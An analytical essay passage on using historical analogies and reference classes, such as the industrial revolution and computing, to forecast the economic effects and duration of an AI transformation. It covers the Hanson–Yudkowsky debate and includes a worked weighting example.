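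Even this one analogy can produce very different forecasts. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, starts from British output per person, which grew by about 0.07 per cent a year between 1252 and 1652 and about 1.02 per cent a year between 1850 and 1913. Some people conclude from this roughly fifteenfold acceleration that growth could speed up tenfold or more again, which would take an economy growing at 2 per cent a year to 20 per cent or more.

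Clancy thinks this is misleading, because individual years with ten times the long-run average growth were fairly common at the start of the industrial revolution and are much rarer today. An acceleration of the same size relative to normal year-to-year variation would now raise growth in leading economies to only about 2.8 per cent a year.

A forecaster could also copy the growth rate. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, points out that Britain's total output grew by 2.3 per cent a year in its strongest period, while the United States averaged 2.2 per cent from 2000 to 2025. By that measure, a repeat of the industrial revolution would hardly change American growth. The same event therefore supports growth forecasts of roughly 2, 3 or 20 per cent, depending on which feature of it the forecaster copies.

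Other analogies add to the range. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the industrial revolution in its effects on work, and to fifty years of computing in how it spreads. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) uses computing as the benchmark. US output per hour grew by roughly 3 per cent a year in a surge that lasted from the late 1990s to the early 2000s, and Frey doubts that AI will match even that.

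### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of class

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about which of these comparisons to trust long before current AI systems existed. Yudkowsky held that an AI able to redesign itself might go from a small project to world domination in about a weekend. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson replies that this would be a sudden and lasting increase in how fast the world's capacities grow, and that only three such increases have happened before, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

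He treats these events as a "useful if weak" guide. They suggest that such accelerations are very rare, that each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and that better ways of sharing innovations were their main cause. Many dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but there have been only three big accelerations, so he thinks one new factor is unlikely to cause another.

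Hanson prefers these categories because they come from the economics of growth, where researchers have tried them out on many real cases. He distrusts categories that people invent specially for AI. In *Vet Abstractions* he says his main criticism of discussions about AI risk is that they use such categories.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, accepts the outside view for tasks such as homework, where each assignment is much like the last. A student who has several times planned to finish ten days early, and each time finished one day early, will probably finish one day early again. He denies that farming, industry and self-improving AI are similar enough to be treated this way, because their causes differ so much.

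Yudkowsky also complains that everyone picks a different reference class, which he calls "reference class tennis". One commenter grouped belief in a technological singularity with prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky himself would choose the origin of life and the switch from evolution to human design. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he objects that calling brains, farming, industry and AI all "singularities" almost settles the conclusion in advance.

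Hanson's growth forecast, as Yudkowsky quotes it, relies heavily on a few data points. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, human hunters doubled in number every 230,000 years and farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles in about 15 years. Hanson projected a next doubling time of one or two weeks. Dividing 15 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups (about 148, 267 and 57 times) gives doubling times from three weeks to three months. The series also switches from brain size to population to economic output.

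Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, adds that a pattern based on so few points could easily be a coincidence, particularly if someone selected them. He thinks each transition already has its own decent explanation and that nothing connects them. A commenter disagreed and suggested that changes in how innovations spread could explain several of the transitions, which is close to Hanson's view.

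Hanson has the better answer to the problem of arbitrary classes. For forecasting economic growth, categories that have helped to explain growth deserve more trust than new ones. But economists tested those categories on economies run by people, so they may not apply to AI systems that redesign themselves. Yudkowsky instead reasons about causes directly, which he concedes yields only weak and vague predictions. In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), he treats having many plausible classes as a sign that an outside view may be unreliable, but it should lower confidence in any forecast, including one based on causes.

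Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, proposes a compromise in which forecasters use several reference classes, weight each by its relevance, and then adjust for what they know about the case. Someone choosing a restaurant might predict how much they will enjoy it by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and their general liking for Asian food. If they then eat a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, they need to adjust that forecast. Muehlhauser also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to remind people that they have chosen one of several.

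This extends similarity weighting from single cases to whole classes. It doesn't determine the weights, and people who disagree about the right class will presumably disagree about its weight. Manheim (2020) argues in *Multitudinous outside views* that any choice of class depends on a prior model of how the world works, so the data alone can't determine it. Still, weights are easier to argue about than analogies, because anyone can change a weight and see whether the answer changes.

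Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks the term "outside view" is now used too broadly. People apply it to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and even dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. The shared name gives these practices some of the credibility that reference class forecasting gained from using large sets of similar cases. He recommends naming the specific method instead. He would call comparing AI with the industrial revolution an analogy, which requires fewer cases and a less close match than reference class forecasting.

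### Why films are easier

In the McKinsey podcast, Lovallo was more optimistic about unfamiliar problems. He said he had never met one for which he couldn't find a reference class, because "there's nothing new under the sun" if one abstracts a little. His example was Colonel Kalev Sepp, who collected 53 past counterinsurgencies within three days during the Iraq War. There have been far fewer industrial revolutions than that. A broader class, such as "new technologies", would supply plenty of cases, but most would have had far smaller effects than the ones in question.

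John Venn's Englishman belonged to many groups at once, and forecasts based on different groups can differ widely. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a story that shows this. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 per cent based on the whole crowd, 10 per cent based on the Scouts and about 33 per cent based on the Canadians.

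Roth and Tolbert show that the problem eases when forecasters make many predictions. Forecasters can group the cases on which two models disagree, then use the outcomes to establish that at least one model is wrong and to help correct it. Two film studios could settle a disagreement this way because their industry releases new films every year and the revenues soon become public. Forecasters of transformative AI can't, because there will be only one transition and its outcome will be known too late to help them forecast it.

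The past transformations also have a lot in common with one another. Railways ran on steam engines and computers run on electricity, and the growth figures that Clancy, Rinehart and Frey use all come from Britain or the United States. This makes it likely that their outcomes are correlated, although it doesn't say how strongly. For *n* cases with the same variance *v* and a correlation of *r* between each pair, the variance of their average is

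$$v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

The average of five independent cases has a variance of 0.20*v*, where *v* is the variance of a single case. If the correlation between cases, *r*, is 0.6 (an invented figure), the variance is 0.68*v*, about what one and a half independent cases would give. Adding more cases barely helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.60*v*.

The correlation among the five cases harms a forecast only if its cause doesn't apply to AI. Suppose past transformations all took decades because firms and schools were slow to adapt. The cases are then a useful guide if AI faces the same delay, but they all mislead in the same direction if AI can do much of the adapting itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement is largely about which is true, and averaging the cases won't settle it.

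The similarity-weighted sum in case-based decision theory has no term for correlation, so a forecaster has to account for it separately. People may be able to do this. Radoc and colleagues asked participants to value a lottery after seeing results from it and from another lottery, and those who knew the two were linked showed no sign of ignoring the link.

Lopsided weights also reduce the benefit of having several cases. The effective number of cases is

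$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1. A forecaster who gives the industrial revolution 90 per cent of the weight, and electricity and computing 5 per cent each, has only about 1.2 effective cases. Mentioning the other two makes the forecast look broader than it is. With a correlation of 0.6 as well, its variance is 0.93*v*, hardly better than for a single analogy.

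### How long would an AI transformation last?

This worked example uses the method and the available history to forecast how many years an AI transformation would last from start to finish. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, drawing on earlier historical work, list five technological transformations with dates. The table adds two invented but defensible sets of weights. The industrial weights suit someone who thinks AI will replace human labour as broadly as steam replaced muscle. The computing weights suit someone who expects firms to adopt AI much as they adopted earlier software.

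| Transformation | Dates | Years | Industrial weights | Computing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steam replace water power | 1770–1800 | 30 | 35% | 5% |
| Steam-powered textiles and railways | 1825–1850 | 25 | 35% | 5% |
| Steel, electricity and engines | 1860–1900 | 40 | 15% | 20% |
| Synthetic materials and electronics | 1930–1950 | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| Computers and telecommunications | 1980– | 46 so far | 5% | 50% |

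The industrial weights give about 30 years and the computing weights about 38. Both are minimums because the list has no end date for the computing transformation. The eight-year gap is modest given how differently the two forecasters see AI.

Decisions about how to define the cases matter more. If the computing transformation ended when its productivity surge did, in about 2005, it lasted 25 years. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that the first two transformations together amount to the first industrial revolution. Counting them as one case, with their combined weight, gives a transformation that lasted 80 years.

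| How the forecaster counts the cases | Industrial weights | Computing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Five cases, computing still under way | 30 years | 38 years |
| Five cases, computing ended in 2005 | 29 years | 27 years |
| Industrial revolution as one case, computing still under way | 66 years | 43 years |

Merging two rows of the table more than doubles the industrial forecast and cuts the effective number of cases under those weights from 3.6 to 1.9. Changing the end date for computing moves the other forecast by about ten years, more than the original gap between the forecasts from the two sets of weights. Someone could therefore move a forecast much closer to the answer they wanted without changing the weights.

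No weighted average of the cases can be as short as the decade that Hassabis expects, because the shortest case lasted 20 years. This is little evidence about whether he is right, since he claims that AI will move faster than anything in the table. A forecaster could instead try to project a trend towards shorter transformations, but the lengths of 30, 25, 40, 20 and at least 46 years don't show one.

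### A procedure for using the analogies

The example suggests starting with a precise outcome. "The impact of AI" could mean a growth rate, an acceleration or a length of time, and the choice can change the answer severalfold. Forecast dates also depend on the outcome, so a forecast of what AI can do is a poor substitute for a forecast of when it will transform the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

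The next step is to agree on the cases before seeing the answer, as Lovallo advises. This matters especially here because, with so few cases, each one has a large effect on the forecast. The forecasters should agree on start and end dates, whether an episode counts as one case or two, and how to treat a transformation that is still going on. Leaving out unfinished transformations would bias the forecast towards those that finished quickly.

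Forecasters should then publish their weights, so that others can substitute their own, and report the spread of outcomes along with the average. In the example, the average is about 30 years, but the cases range from 20 years to at least 46, and a different way of counting gives 66. Giving the effective number of cases would also help readers see when a forecast that lists five analogies depends mostly on one or two.

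The forecaster should adjust for current evidence about AI only after this. That evidence is mixed. According to Sarma and colleagues, the length of task that AI agents could complete with a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the pace may since have increased. But US labour productivity grew by only 0.2 per cent in the year to the end of 2025, according to a measure cited by Frey that strips out the effect of running people and machines harder.

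The two findings are compatible, since the first measures what AI can do and the second measures what the economy has gained from it so far. Some experts Sarma and colleagues describe expect human-level AI fairly soon but think regulation, shortages of robots and the time organisations need to change will slow the economic transformation. Evidence about adoption is a better guide to the length of the transformation than evidence about ability, unless the AI systems themselves speed up adoption.

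This adjustment can easily change the forecast more than all the earlier steps. A forecaster who starts from 38 years and judges that AI will spread twice as fast as computers did ends up at 19 years, below every case in the table. That may be a sensible forecast, but a single judgment about AI has halved the original figure. The forecaster should show the adjustment as a separate step, with reasons, so that readers don't think the historical cases established the result.
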